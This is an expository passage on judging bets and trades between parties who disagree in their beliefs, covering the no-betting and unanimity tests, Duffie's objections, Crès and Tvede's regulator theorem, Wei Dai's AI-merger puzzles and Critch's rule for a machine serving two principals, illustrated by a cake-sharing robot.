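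### Beliefs that nobody holds

The no-betting test allows any p₀, including one that puts all the probability on a single state. A deal therefore meets the test's second condition if there is at least one possible state in which everyone affected gains. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with Abigail and Bart, who each have 2 units of income in each of three possible states. They can invest it in a joint project that returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest.

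If the three states were equally likely, Abigail and Bart would each expect 7/3 from the deal, more than the 2 they would have without it, so the deal passes the no-betting test. But any shared belief that favours the deal for both must give state 3 a probability above 20%, and both of them give it zero. Under every mixture of their actual beliefs, the deal lowers their joint income from 4 to 3, so the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights ranks it below doing nothing.

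Gilboa and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and an observer can't rule out that both are. Another of their examples makes this more plausible. Amy gives three states probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and Bruce gives them 30%, 32.5% and 37.5%. A swap gives Amy 1 more in state 1 and 1 less in state 3, and gives Bruce 1 more in state 2 and 1 less in state 1. Each expects to gain, and both would still expect to gain if they shared a belief of 32.5%, 37.5% and 30%. No mixture of their beliefs can produce this one, because both consider state 3 at least as likely as state 2. Still, neither would have to change any figure by more than 7.5 percentage points to reach it, so anyone who treats their probabilities as rough estimates has little reason to exclude it. Abigail and Bart, by contrast, would have to accept something they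 both consider impossible.

With complete freedom to choose p₀, any bet could pass the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that one could add a far-fetched state in which the bet brings everyone eternal bliss, then choose a p₀ that makes this state likely, although nobody gives it any probability. Their test therefore needs a sensible list of possible states, drawn up in advance.

Parties can also get a bet past the no-betting test by splitting it into two steps. Gayer and colleagues construct one swap that suits both parties at shared beliefs between 1/3 and 2/5, and a second that suits both between 3/5 and 2/3. Each swap passes the test, but together they amount to a bet that doesn't suit both parties at any shared belief. No series of passing steps can add up to a bet unless the parties' total resources change along the way.

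Qu's (2017) belief-consistent test closes part of the gap. It also requires a shared belief that favours the deal, but this belief must match the parties' own on every event to which they all assign the same probability. Qu argues that only conflict between people's beliefs justifies overruling them, so their beliefs should stand where they agree. The test requires only that nobody lose under the shared belief, so the oil bet passes with a shared probability of exactly one half, but even a tiny fee makes it fail.

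Qu's own example is a pillow with three possible fillings. Alice and an opponent agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, which would make the pillow a limited edition. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of polyester and a 10% chance of feather, and her opponent thinks the reverse. They buy the pillow for $90. If it is goose down, they share the cost, resell it for $150 and make $30 each. Otherwise they cut it open, and whoever guessed wrong bears the whole cost and pays the other $10. Each expects to gain $1 by their own beliefs. The bet passes the no-betting test because both would expect to gain under some shared belief, such as 20% feather, 70% goose down and 10% polyester. But if the chance of goose down stays at the agreed 10%, the pair together lose $75 on average, so at least one of them must have an expected loss and the bet fails Qu's test.

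The table compares the tests on seven deals. Its last column compares the parties' total gain with no deal, using equal weights.

| Deal | No-betting test | Qu's test | Unanimity test | Total at the mixtures of their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil bet with a small fee | fails | fails | fails | lower |
| Agnes and Barry's start-up | passes | passes | passes | higher |
| Ada and Babbage's start-up | passes | passes | fails | higher |
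| Plot with the special use, price 44 | passes | passes | fails | higher |
| Amy and Bruce's swap | passes | passes | fails | equal at Amy's belief, otherwise lower |
| Pillow with three fillings | passes | fails | fails | lower |
| Abigail and Bart's project | passes | fails | fails | lower |

Amy and Bruce's swap passes Qu's test because they don't assign exactly the same probability to any of the three states. They agree only that state 3 is at least as likely as state 2, which Qu's condition doesn't cover. The condition would have applied if they had agreed exactly on the probability of one state, so the test depends too much on coincidence. As in the urn example, people can also agree on a probability that their pooled evidence would refute, and Qu's test would still require the shared belief to match it.

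Brunnermeier and colleagues impose a similar restriction in some cases. Suppose all motorists know the average accident rate, but each thinks accidents happen to other people. Only beliefs that fit the known average then count as reasonable, which lets a planner assess a seat-belt law even though the motorists aren't trading with one another.

The stricter tests also require more information. The no-betting test requires knowing the parties' utilities, and their willingness to trade reveals the rest. All the others also require the parties' actual probabilities, which people may misreport if approval of a deal depends on them.

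### When each party has a range of beliefs

So far each party has had a single probability for each event, but many people would give a range, such as 10% to 50%. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) say that someone unambiguously prefers one option to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility as the second at every probability in that person's range. Their unambiguous Pareto principle requires a group to share any such preference that all its members have. Unlike the tests above, this principle constrains the beliefs a group may use.

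Danan and colleagues assume that tastes vary enough for each member to care about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent. They prove that a group following the principle must then add up its members' utilities with fixed priority weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and use only probabilities that lie within the range of every member with a positive weight. For example, if the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%, the European Commission must stay between 40% and 50%. If the ranges don't overlap, the Commission can follow the principle only by giving one of the governments no weight.

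Ann and Bob's original beliefs are single-point ranges, 2/3 and 1/3, which don't overlap. The principle would require a group to endorse their bet, which the group could do consistently only by giving one of them no weight. If they had wider ranges, both would expect to profit across their whole ranges only if Ann's lay entirely above one half and Bob's entirely below it, which is impossible if they share even one plausible probability. More generally, if everyone expects to gain throughout their own range and the ranges overlap, everyone expects to gain at any probability in the overlap. The deal then passes the no-betting test with a belief that everybody finds plausible, which removes the objection about beliefs that nobody holds.

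When the ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues apply the principle only to choices where everyone has the same tastes about the possible outcomes. The group may then use any average of probabilities its members find plausible. In the climate example, this allows any probability from 10% to 60%, and it would still do so if the French range shrank to 10% to 30%. The limited principle doesn't cover the oil bet, because Ann and Bob each want the money for themselves.

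Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who have exactly the same set of plausible priors. They note that people often withhold judgment, as voters do when they abstain, and propose that a group should also respect its members' agreement to withhold it. If no member is prepared to say that X is at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't say so either.

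In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, two politicians with opposed ideologies, say a liberal and a conservative, consider a reform. The status quo gives each a utility of 0. The reform gives the liberal 30 and the conservative −70 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both think the first state has a probability somewhere between 20% and 80%. The liberal would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the probability were 80%, and the conservative would if it were 20%. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and under the principle the group can't say so either. But their combined utility from the reform is −40 in both states. The two politicians are relying on opposite ends of the shared range, and no single probability makes the reform good for both.

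Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are varied enough, a group that follows this principle can count the tastes of two or more members only if those members all assign the same single probability to every event. If the group counts someone who has a range of probabilities rather than a single one, it must ignore everyone else's tastes, even those of members who share the same range.

Kurata and Nakamura's remedy, like that of Danan and colleagues, is to limit the principle to choices over which tastes agree. Suppose that the reform gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so that it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 70%. One politician considers probabilities from 60% to 80% plausible, and the other considers 20% to 30% plausible. Both ranges include probabilities below 70%, so neither politician is prepared to endorse the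 reform. A group that adopted 80% as its belief would endorse it, which the limited principle of Danan and colleagues permits but Kurata and Nakamura's version forbids. Their version requires that, whenever one plausible probability is picked from each member, the group's own range include some average of those picks. If the picks are 60% and 30%, no average exceeds 60%, so the group must keep a probability at which the reform is a bad idea.

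## The defence of current beliefs, 2014 to 2018

The stricter tests all withhold approval from some deals that everyone involved wants. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014), Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, objected to this approach soon after economists proposed it. He was responding mainly to Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who wanted a government agency to approve new financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie argued that there is no compelling reason to stop consenting adults from betting, that beliefs deserve as much respect as tastes, and that nobody can tell beliefs from tastes by watching what people choose.

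### Consenting adults

Duffie imagines two investors who both know that they are trading only because they disagree, and that no single probability would make the trade profitable for both. They want to go ahead anyway. He assumes that nobody else stands to lose, and sets aside bets that might bring down a major financial firm, since harm to outsiders is a familiar reason to regulate. Economists usually think that a deal both parties prefer should go ahead, and Duffie asks why this one should be treated differently. He says he is no fan of gambling, and he is open to an exception for addicts with a demonstrable neurological condition.

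This objection is strong against banning such bets, but not against the weaker step of declining to endorse them. It has more force against Gilboa and colleagues' suggestion that lawmakers might reasonably consider limiting trades that come too close to pure betting. But it doesn't justify a pension fund's bets, because the fund's members never agreed to the belief on which it stakes their savings.

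### Beliefs and tastes

Duffie also asks for a principle that would allow trade based on different utilities but not trade based on different probabilities. In expected utility theory, both are part of a person's preferences, and he thinks both reflect personal taste.

In reply, Gilboa and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's remark that it makes sense to ask an expert what probabilities to hold, but not what tastes to have. Someone who might retire to Greenland in twenty years would want a climate expert's estimate of temperatures there, and would value it because it reflects more than the expert's taste. Gayer and colleagues add that argument can change beliefs, but they don't expect it to change tastes. In their example, a ring is for sale at $100. If the buyer wants it because it is beautiful, nobody has a reason to interfere. But if the buyer wants it because he believes it foretells the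 future, and the seller believes it doesn't, they have something to discuss before the sale.

The reply works well for beliefs that more evidence could change, but less well for priors. The seller and buyer of the plot still disagree after both have read the drill result, and an expert with no further evidence can tell them little. Their remaining disagreement looks more like the personal taste that Duffie describes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their analysis is useless to anyone who considers probabilities only a device for representing choices. They call that view coherent but don't find it helpful for thinking about financial markets, where people constantly criticise one another's forecasts.

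### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

Duffie's remaining objection rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose a person gives state s a probability pₛ and gets utility uₛ from an option if that state occurs. The option's expected utility is the sum of the terms pₛuₛ. Now multiply the state's probability by any positive number k and divide the utility of every outcome in that state by k:

(k × pₛ) × (uₛ / k) = pₛuₛ

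The term is unchanged, so every option keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. If only one state's probability changes, the probabilities no longer add up to one. Dividing them all by their new total fixes this and scales every option's expected utility equally, so the ranking stays the same. The method can't change a probability of zero, because zero times anything is zero.

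In the oil bet, Ann gives a high price a probability of 2/3, and a dollar is worth 1 to her at either price. Using k = 3/4 for a high price and k = 3/2 for a low one redescribes her as someone who gives each price a probability of 1/2, but to whom a dollar is worth 4/3 if oil is expensive and 2/3 if it is cheap. Bob can likewise be redescribed as having the same belief and the opposite needs. Perhaps Ann heats her house with oil and Bob works on a rig that lays people off when the price falls. At the shared belief of 1/2, each expects to gain 1/2 × 4/3 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 from the bet, the same as under the first description. The bet fails the no-betting test under the first description and passes it under the second, although Ann and Bob would behave identically in both.

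Duffie gives a version for financial markets. Under standard assumptions about risk, an investor who is more optimistic about a share than her counterparty makes the same trade as an investor who shares the counterparty's forecast but already stands to lose if the share rises. The first is speculating and the second is hedging. Duffie asks whether a regulator should make an investor prove that she has such an exposure, and how she could. The Volcker rule, which restricts speculation by US banks but exempts hedging and market making, raises the same problem. A dealer who buys shares from a client who expects the price to fall may be providing a service or betting against the client. On an anonymous exchange, an algorithm may split an order among many counterparties, which makes it even harder to tell why each party is trading.

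The natural reply is that a regulator can look at more than choices, for example by asking Ann what she thinks will happen to the price of oil and checking how she heats her house. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a stated belief is informative, though less so if the person's behaviour contradicts it. They also propose that their imagined regulator list the permitted utility functions in advance, with more risk aversion for a pension fund than for a hedge fund. A fund couldn't then excuse a bet by claiming a special need for money when oil is expensive. Such a list makes sense for a fund, which has no tastes of its own, but a private person may really have such a need.

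Watching how people respond to evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The seller of the plot, who puts the chance of ore at 10%, behaves exactly like someone who puts it at 50% but counts every gain and loss nine times as heavily if there is no ore. A positive drill result raises the first person's probability to 50% and the second's to 90%. The second person then gives ore a weight of 0.9 and no ore a weight of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so they weigh the two possibilities equally, as the first person does. An observer can infer how strongly each person thinks the drill result bears on whether there is ore, but not which prior they started from.

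### Probability as a measure of caring

In online discussions of decision theory, some people take this equivalence further and treat a probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about a possible world. On this reading, the seller of the plot cares more than the buyer about what happens in worlds without the ore, and the two don't disagree about whether it is there. Their different priors are then different values, so the sale is as unobjectionable as Mary and John's exchange of fruit. Two agents that had shared all their evidence could adopt the same prior, express their remaining disagreement in their utilities, and combine those utilities in a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If one agent gave some world a probability of zero, the other could have everything in that world without the first losing anything it cares about.

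On this reading, the phrase "more accurate beliefs" keeps part of its meaning, since a seller who misread the file on the plot still made an error and a drill result is still worth having. But the buyer's prior could not be better founded than the seller's, just as a preference for bananas cannot be better founded than a preference for mangos. The stricter tests also rest on the premise that at least one party to a bet is wrong, which would no longer follow.

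The reading is hard to accept for questions like whether land contains ore or what oil prices will be. The translation reproduces a person's choices, but people also use probabilities to forecast. A geologist who gives many plots a 10% chance of having ore has a good forecasting record if one in ten of them has it, and there is no comparable record for how much someone cares about a possibility. A seller who learned that there was ore under the land would probably not say that they had cared less about what happened in that case. The reading is more plausible for priors about questions so remote or unusual that no track record could bear on them.

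### Four traders and a regulator

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, concede to critics of betting that beliefs and tastes can be separated. They then ask whether a regulator could block bets without contradicting itself. They add two traders with risks to get rid of, Cai and Djal, to the example of Ann and Bob. The table shows amounts in dollars, first for a high oil price and then for a low one.

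| Trader | Starts with | Chance of a high price | Utility | Trade | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 1 | 2/3 | money | +1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Bob | 1, 1 | 1/3 | money | −1, +1 | 0, 2 |
| Cai | 2, 0.10 | 2/3 | logarithm of money | −1, +1 | 1, 1.10 |
| Djal | 0.10, 2 | 1/3 | logarithm of money | +1, −1 | 1.10, 1 |

With logarithmic utility, having only ten cents is very bad, so Cai and Djal will each give up a dollar in their good state to get one in their bad state. Each one's expected utility rises from about −0.31 to 0.03. If they trade with each other, both are buying insurance, and they would still want the deal if they swapped beliefs. If Ann and Bob trade with each other, they are making the familiar bet. But Ann could also trade with Cai, and Bob with Djal, and the two people in each of those pairs agree about oil.

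Crès and Tvede propose three conditions (axioms) for a regulator who must allow or ban trades that the parties want:

- Unanimity: allow any such trade among people who all have the same beliefs.
- Merge-Proofness of Autarky: if several unrelated trades are allowed, each among people with the same beliefs, allow them when they are submitted together as one.
- Independence of Irrelevant Trade: if two unrelated trades are allowed together, allow each of them alone.

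Each condition sounds modest, but together they force the regulator to allow the oil bet:

1. Ann and Cai share a belief, and so do Bob and Djal. By Unanimity, the regulator allows both trades.
2. By Merge-Proofness, it also allows the two trades as a single package.
3. The package specifies only what each of the four starts and ends with. It would look exactly the same if Ann had traded with Bob and Cai with Djal.
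4. By Independence, the regulator must still allow the package when Cai and Djal drop out. That leaves Ann and Bob with their bet.

The general proof does the same for any trade the parties want. For each party, Crès and Tvede invent a partner who has the same beliefs and so little money in some states that the partner would gladly take the other side. A party whose wealth does not change gets two partners, who trade with each other. Under Unanimity and Merge-Proofness, all these trades are allowed as one package. The original parties' gains and losses add up to zero in every state, so the partners' do too. The partners therefore count as a separate group trading among themselves, and under Independence they can be removed, which leaves the original trade allowed. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow everything. Crès and Tvede show that this also holds if the regulator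 sees only trades that could arise at competitive market prices, and if people have ranges of probabilities instead of single ones.

### What changes when trades are pooled

The no-betting and unanimity tests satisfy Unanimity and Independence but break Merge-Proofness. Ann and Cai both gain at a shared belief of 2/3, and Bob and Djal both gain at 1/3. When the trades are pooled, all four people must gain at the same belief, which is impossible because Ann and Bob can't both gain at any shared belief. The belief-neutral criterion breaks Merge-Proofness and Independence. It also breaks Unanimity if the planner uses a fixed set of reasonable beliefs unconnected to the traders' own.

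Crès and Tvede illustrate why breaking Merge-Proofness might be a fault. Suppose there are many pairs like Ann and Cai, and one pair like Bob and Djal. That one pair, who trade with nobody else, would make the whole package fail. This is an absurd rule for deciding what people may do, because Ann has done nothing to Bob and may never have heard of him.

It is more reasonable as a rule for deciding what an outsider can endorse. Crès and Tvede discuss a case in which two people must each decide whether to take a pink pill. The same choice would save both their lives and the other would kill them, but one believes they should take the pill and the other believes they should refuse it. A regulator who hears from only one of them has nothing useful to say, but one who hears from both knows that one of them is about to die. Considering the two decisions together adds no new act, but it shows that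 the two plans can't both be good.

Ann and Cai together have $3 if oil is expensive and only $1.10 if it is cheap, so one of them has to bear some risk, and Ann doesn't mind bearing it. But all four traders together have $4.10 either way, so Cai and Djal could insure each other and leave Ann and Bob with their safe dollars. Ann and Bob therefore don't need to take any risk once the trades are pooled, and an outsider can reasonably approve of each trade alone and still not call the package an improvement for everyone.

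A regulator could keep Merge-Proofness by approving any package that divides into separate trades, each of which passes the no-betting test. The package of four would then pass, but Ann and Bob's bet would fail on its own, which breaks Independence. Crès and Tvede object to regulation that depends on how trades are divided up. The four people start and end in the same positions whoever trades with whom, and only the clearing house's accounts differ. Ann and Bob would have a reason to waste time looking for people like Cai and Djal. This loophole is limited, because a chain of approved trades can't add up to a bet unless the parties' total resources change. Ann and Bob would need real partners with risks to shed, not the hypothetical ones used in the proof.

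Crès and Tvede see a wider danger in judging people's separate choices together. No single probability that God exists would justify both the believer's religious observance and the unbeliever's lack of it, yet few people would want the state to intervene for that reason. They warn that public action could become very intrusive if disagreement among people who merely live in the same uncertain world were grounds for coercion.

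### When the regulator knows more

The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the traders' beliefs and tastes but has no information about how likely the states are. Crès and Tvede say that a regulator that knows more could sensibly break Unanimity. Suppose it had excellent evidence that the chance of a high oil price was only 10%. Ann and Cai both put the chance at 2/3, but at 10% Ann loses 80 cents on average by trading with Cai. Their agreement no longer gives the regulator a reason to think the trade is good for both, so the first step of the argument for allowing everything fails.

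So the theorem is a good defence of current beliefs against a regulator who knows no more than the traders and objects only that their beliefs conflict. It directly challenges using the stricter tests to justify a ban, because those tests were designed for use without knowing who is right. It does not apply to a judgment based on more evidence than the parties have. A regulator with such evidence could publish it instead of banning the trade. If Ann accepted the evidence, she would no longer want the trade, but the case is harder if she reads it and still disagrees.

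### Who decides which beliefs are accurate

Someone has to decide whether Ann's belief or the regulator's should count. Duffie asks what should happen if society thinks one party's beliefs are reasonably accurate and the other's are wrong. His example is an investor who thinks a market is in a bubble when most others don't. If officials agree with the majority, a rule against trading on inaccurate beliefs would stop the sceptic from betting on a crash, even though often no statistical test could show in advance who is right. Other people would also lose the warning that such trades might have given them.

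An authority that makes an honest mistake can do more damage than the error it meant to correct. In the sale of the plot at 44 to the neighbour who has a special use for it, an official who puts the chance of ore at 50% concludes that the seller would lose 16, and blocks the sale. This destroys a total gain of 30, whatever the chance of ore really is. If 10% was the better-founded estimate, the official has also deprived the seller of an expected gain of 16 while trying to protect them. The official could have avoided both losses by telling the seller about the evidence or suggesting a higher price.

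The power is also easy to abuse, because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. An official who wants to help a friend buy the land cheaply could announce that the chance of ore was 5%, and finding ore later wouldn't refute this. Only a record of many forecasts, published before the outcomes were known, would expose an official who did this regularly. The no-betting test needs less of this power because nobody has to say who is right, but somebody still has to list the possible states and decide what utility functions a fund may claim to have.

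These are good reasons to leave private traders alone in most cases, although whoever has the worse-founded belief will lose on average. They are less helpful when a group has to act as one. Gilboa and colleagues note that a country deciding whether to use nuclear power or wage a war has to decide for everyone at once, and can't leave each citizen to trade on their own opinion. A joint agent that controls both parties' property is in the same position, so its owners need a rule for whose probabilities it will use.

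## A machine that serves two parties who disagree, 2008 to 2017

Before anyone had worked out a rule for such a joint agent, Wei Dai asked whether AI systems would want to create one. In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 post to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared the two ways in which companies cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with information the other side hides. Merging removes some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep its managers working for the owners. Dai thought that two AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, checking its design once, and giving it everything they owned. He suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason. In a closing note for specialists, he added that the new AI would average the old ones' priors as well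 as their utilities.

Within two months he found a case in which the AIs would refuse. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines that two AIs come across an alien safe with a combination lock. Starting the next day, they can try combinations for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their priors and guesses differ.

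An AI that stays independent expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its try, which is better than 2. A merged AI with averaged beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 from a try and doesn't try either guess. If each AI gave its remaining 10% to the other's guess, the average would rise to 50%, but a try would still be worth only 1.5. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard might agree to merge only into one that is irrational by that standard. He suspected that decision theory, created for individuals, needed a broader idea of rationality for agents that represent groups.

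He did not mention that the two guesses can't both be right. Under any shared belief, their chances add up to at most 100%. A try is worthwhile only if its guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, so no shared belief makes both tries worthwhile. If the contents go to whichever AI opens the safe, the owners together give up 4 on the two tries and win back at most 3. The merged AI would save its owners from a certain joint loss, but they refuse to create it because each is sure the other will bear the loss. The manager who used one belief for the sale of the plot was in the same position.

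In Dai's other example, two AIs agree about the facts. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that adds these utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal would therefore refuse to merge. It might accept a coin toss between the goals, but the merged AI would have no reason to toss the coin.

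### Choosing a plan for every observation

Critch's 2017 paper describes machines that two such parties would agree to build. The machine runs for a fixed number of steps, and at each step it receives an observation and then acts. The parties choose its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible sequence of observations and earlier actions. Critch uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions by a machine that can't see the state of the world directly.

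Each party has its own POMDP, which contains that party's probabilities for the initial state of the world, for how the world will respond to the machine's actions, and for what the machine will observe in each state. It also contains the party's utility for each possible history of the world. The parties must agree on which actions the machine can take, which observations it might receive and how long it will run, but they can disagree about everything else.

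Critch assumes that the policy and each party's beliefs are common knowledge between the parties, and that they still disagree once they have finished learning from each other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the paper, uses "priors" to mean the beliefs that the parties hold when they create the machine, so these priors may already rest on a great deal of evidence.

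Critch defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy would give both parties a higher expected utility, each by its own beliefs. In the interview with Filan, he justified this aim by saying that a mediator can't know exactly what each party's BATNA is worth, so any improvement for one party that leaves the other no worse off may be what keeps the first in the negotiation. MIRI, the institute where Critch worked, announced the result in *New paper* with AI developers in mind. Developers disagree widely about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and MIRI hoped that a better way to settle such disagreements would make cooperation more attractive than a race.

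### From a policy to a pair of weights

The proof begins by plotting each policy as a point on a graph. One coordinate is the first party's expected utility according to the first party's beliefs, and the other is the second party's expected utility according to the second party's beliefs. Before acting, the machine can also choose at random between two policies and then follow the chosen one permanently. If each policy has a probability of one half, the result is the point midway between the two policies' points, and other probabilities give the other points on the line between them. The points that the machine can reach therefore form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

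A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this region. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The slope of this line gives two priority weights, w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, and the policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the first and second parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Harsanyi's proof needed lotteries whose odds everyone accepted. This proof still needs the parties to agree about the machine's random draw, but not about anything outside the machine.

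This formula makes both of Dai's mergers acceptable. If each AI at the safe cares only about its own dollar and what its own try brings in, the machine values each try by the beliefs of the AI that wants it. It finds an expected gain of 0.7 both times and tries both combinations. The AIs would agree to build this machine, although it costs them at least 1 between them. For the paperclips and staples, suppose the machine could achieve the paperclip goal with a probability of 60% or the staple goal with 50%. Weights of 5/11 and 6/11 make the two goals equally good, so it can toss a coin between them without lowering the weighted sum.

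If w₂ is zero, the formula allows the machine to waste things that the second party wants, even when this doesn't help the first. Such a policy is Pareto optimal by Critch's definition, because no alternative is better for both. Critch and Russell use the stricter definition, which excludes any policy that could be changed to help one party without hurting the other. Every policy that meets the stricter definition still maximises a weighted sum, but a policy that maximises the sum with a zero weight may not meet it.

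### How observations change the weights

The weights so far apply to the policy as a whole, as the parties judge it before the machine starts. To find out what the machine does after a particular sequence of observations h, one can write each party's expected utility as a sum over all the sequences that might occur. If Pᵢ(h) is the probability party i gives to the sequence h, the part of the total that belongs to h is

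w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h]

where E₁[U₁ | h] is what the first party would expect after seeing h. What the machine does after one complete sequence has no effect on what it can achieve after a different one. The best policy therefore makes each of these parts as large as possible, and for a machine that acts several times one can work this out backwards from the last step.

After h, then, the machine acts as if the parties' priority weights were w₁P₁(h) and w₂P₂(h). When a new observation o arrives, the rule is

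new weight = old weight × the probability that the party had given to o

Each party's probability for the observation o takes into account everything the machine has already seen and done. Only the ratio of the weights affects what the machine does, so one can rescale them to add up to 1. A party gains no weight by predicting the machine's actions, because the rule counts only predictions of what the machine will observe.

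After a positive drill result, the manager of the plot of land, using an averaged belief, had to raise the buyer's weight from 50% to 74%. Critch's rule makes the same change to priority weights that start out equal. After a negative result, to which the seller gave a probability of 82% and the buyer 50%, the weights become 62% for the seller and 38% for the buyer. The buyer's priority weight determines how much the manager cares about the buyer's welfare, whereas the weight in the averaged belief determined only how far the manager trusted the buyer's forecasts.

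If the parties share all their beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so each observation multiplies both weights by the same number. The ratio of the weights never changes, and the formula becomes Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. Even if the parties disagree about other things, an observation to which they gave the same probability leaves the ratio unchanged.

Critch says the proof needs only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that nobody had published it earlier because the people who study sequences of decisions and those who study disagreement had rarely combined the two subjects.

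### The cake

The paper's main example concerns Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will share out a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or give them half each. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will see a red cake and a 10% chance that it will see a green one, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares what colour the cake is.

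In Critch's version, the parties disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, and in Critch and Russell's, about the cake itself. The result is the same in both, so a party who understands the sensors can gain weight in the robot's decisions without knowing more about cakes.

Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. An even split would give each 20, so both prefer the bet.

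The rule for the weights produces this policy. From equal weights, seeing red changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The robot then compares three weighted totals:

- the whole cake for Alice: 0.9 × 30 = 27
- half each: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20
- the whole cake for Bob: 0.1 × 30 = 3

More generally, if Alice's weight is w when the robot acts, these options are worth 30w, 20 and 30(1 − w). Alice gets the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, Bob gets it if hers is below 1/3, and otherwise they share it.

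A change of weight doesn't always change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, seeing red would give Alice a weight of 0.6 and the robot would still cut the cake in half. They would also have chosen this beforehand, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them. Or suppose they are 90% sure, as before, but half a cake is worth 28. The robot then splits the cake despite Alice's weight of 0.9, and again both would have preferred the split to a bet worth 27.

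The starting weights don't have to be equal. The table shows what the robot does for each range of starting weights, and the utility Alice and Bob each expect given their own beliefs.

| Alice's starting weight | If the robot sees red | If it sees green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
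| 18% to 82% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

All five policies are Pareto optimal by the parties' current beliefs, including the two that ignore one of them. Cutting the cake in half whatever its colour is not Pareto optimal, because both parties prefer the bet. The theorem therefore leaves most of the bargaining unsettled. Critch says that nobody would expect two nations to accept a policy that serves only one of them, and that a satisfactory theory would have to account for each side's BATNA, the best it can get without a deal. If Bob can get half the cake by refusing the deal, for example, he has no reason to accept the fourth policy, which gives him only 18.

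Choosing the weights may not determine a single policy either. At a starting weight of exactly 9/11, or about 82%, the third and fourth policies have the same weighted total, and so does any random choice between them. A fair coin toss would give Alice 28 and Bob 22.5, but the weights give the robot no reason to prefer that toss to either policy. Critch suggests slightly adjusting the parties' utilities to curve the edge of the region, so that each pair of weights would pick out a single point.

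### Why fixed weights cannot reproduce the bet

Suppose instead that the robot gives Alice a fixed weight r and Bob 1 − r, looks at the cake and then maximises the weighted sum. The colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake, so giving it all to Alice, halving it and giving it all to Bob are worth 30r, 20 and 30(1 − r) whether it is red or green. Alice always gets everything if r is above 2/3, and Bob always does if r is below 1/3. Between those values, the robot always cuts the cake in half and each expects 20.

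At r = 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake is as good as splitting it, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. But it would never give Bob more than half, so his expected utility would be at most 20. At r = 1/3, Alice's would be at most 20 for the same reason. The robot could reproduce the bet only if giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob were both best at the same weight. These options are equally good only at r = 1/2, where each is worth 15 and splitting the cake is worth 20. Every robot with fixed weights therefore leaves Alice or Bob, or both, with an expected utility of 20 or less, while the bet would give each of them 27.

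### The bet under a shared belief

Let p be a shared probability that the robot sees red. The bet gives Alice 30p and Bob 30(1 − p) on average, which add up to 30 whatever p is, while the even split gives them a total of 40. If the true chance of red is 90%, Alice gets 27 on average and Bob gets 3. By their own beliefs they expected a total of 54, which is more than the 40 that the cake can give them at most.

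The total is lower with the bet because the second half of the cake is worth less than the first. The winner gains 10 by getting the whole cake instead of half, and the loser gives up 20. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because Alice prefers it to an even split only if p is above 2/3, and Bob only if p is below 1/3.

The bet is also not Pareto optimal under the shared belief of 90%. The robot could ignore the colour and choose at random, giving Alice the whole cake with 70% probability and cutting it in half with 30% probability. Alice would still get 27 on average, but Bob would average 6 instead of 3. A similar improvement exists for every value of p except 0% and 100%.

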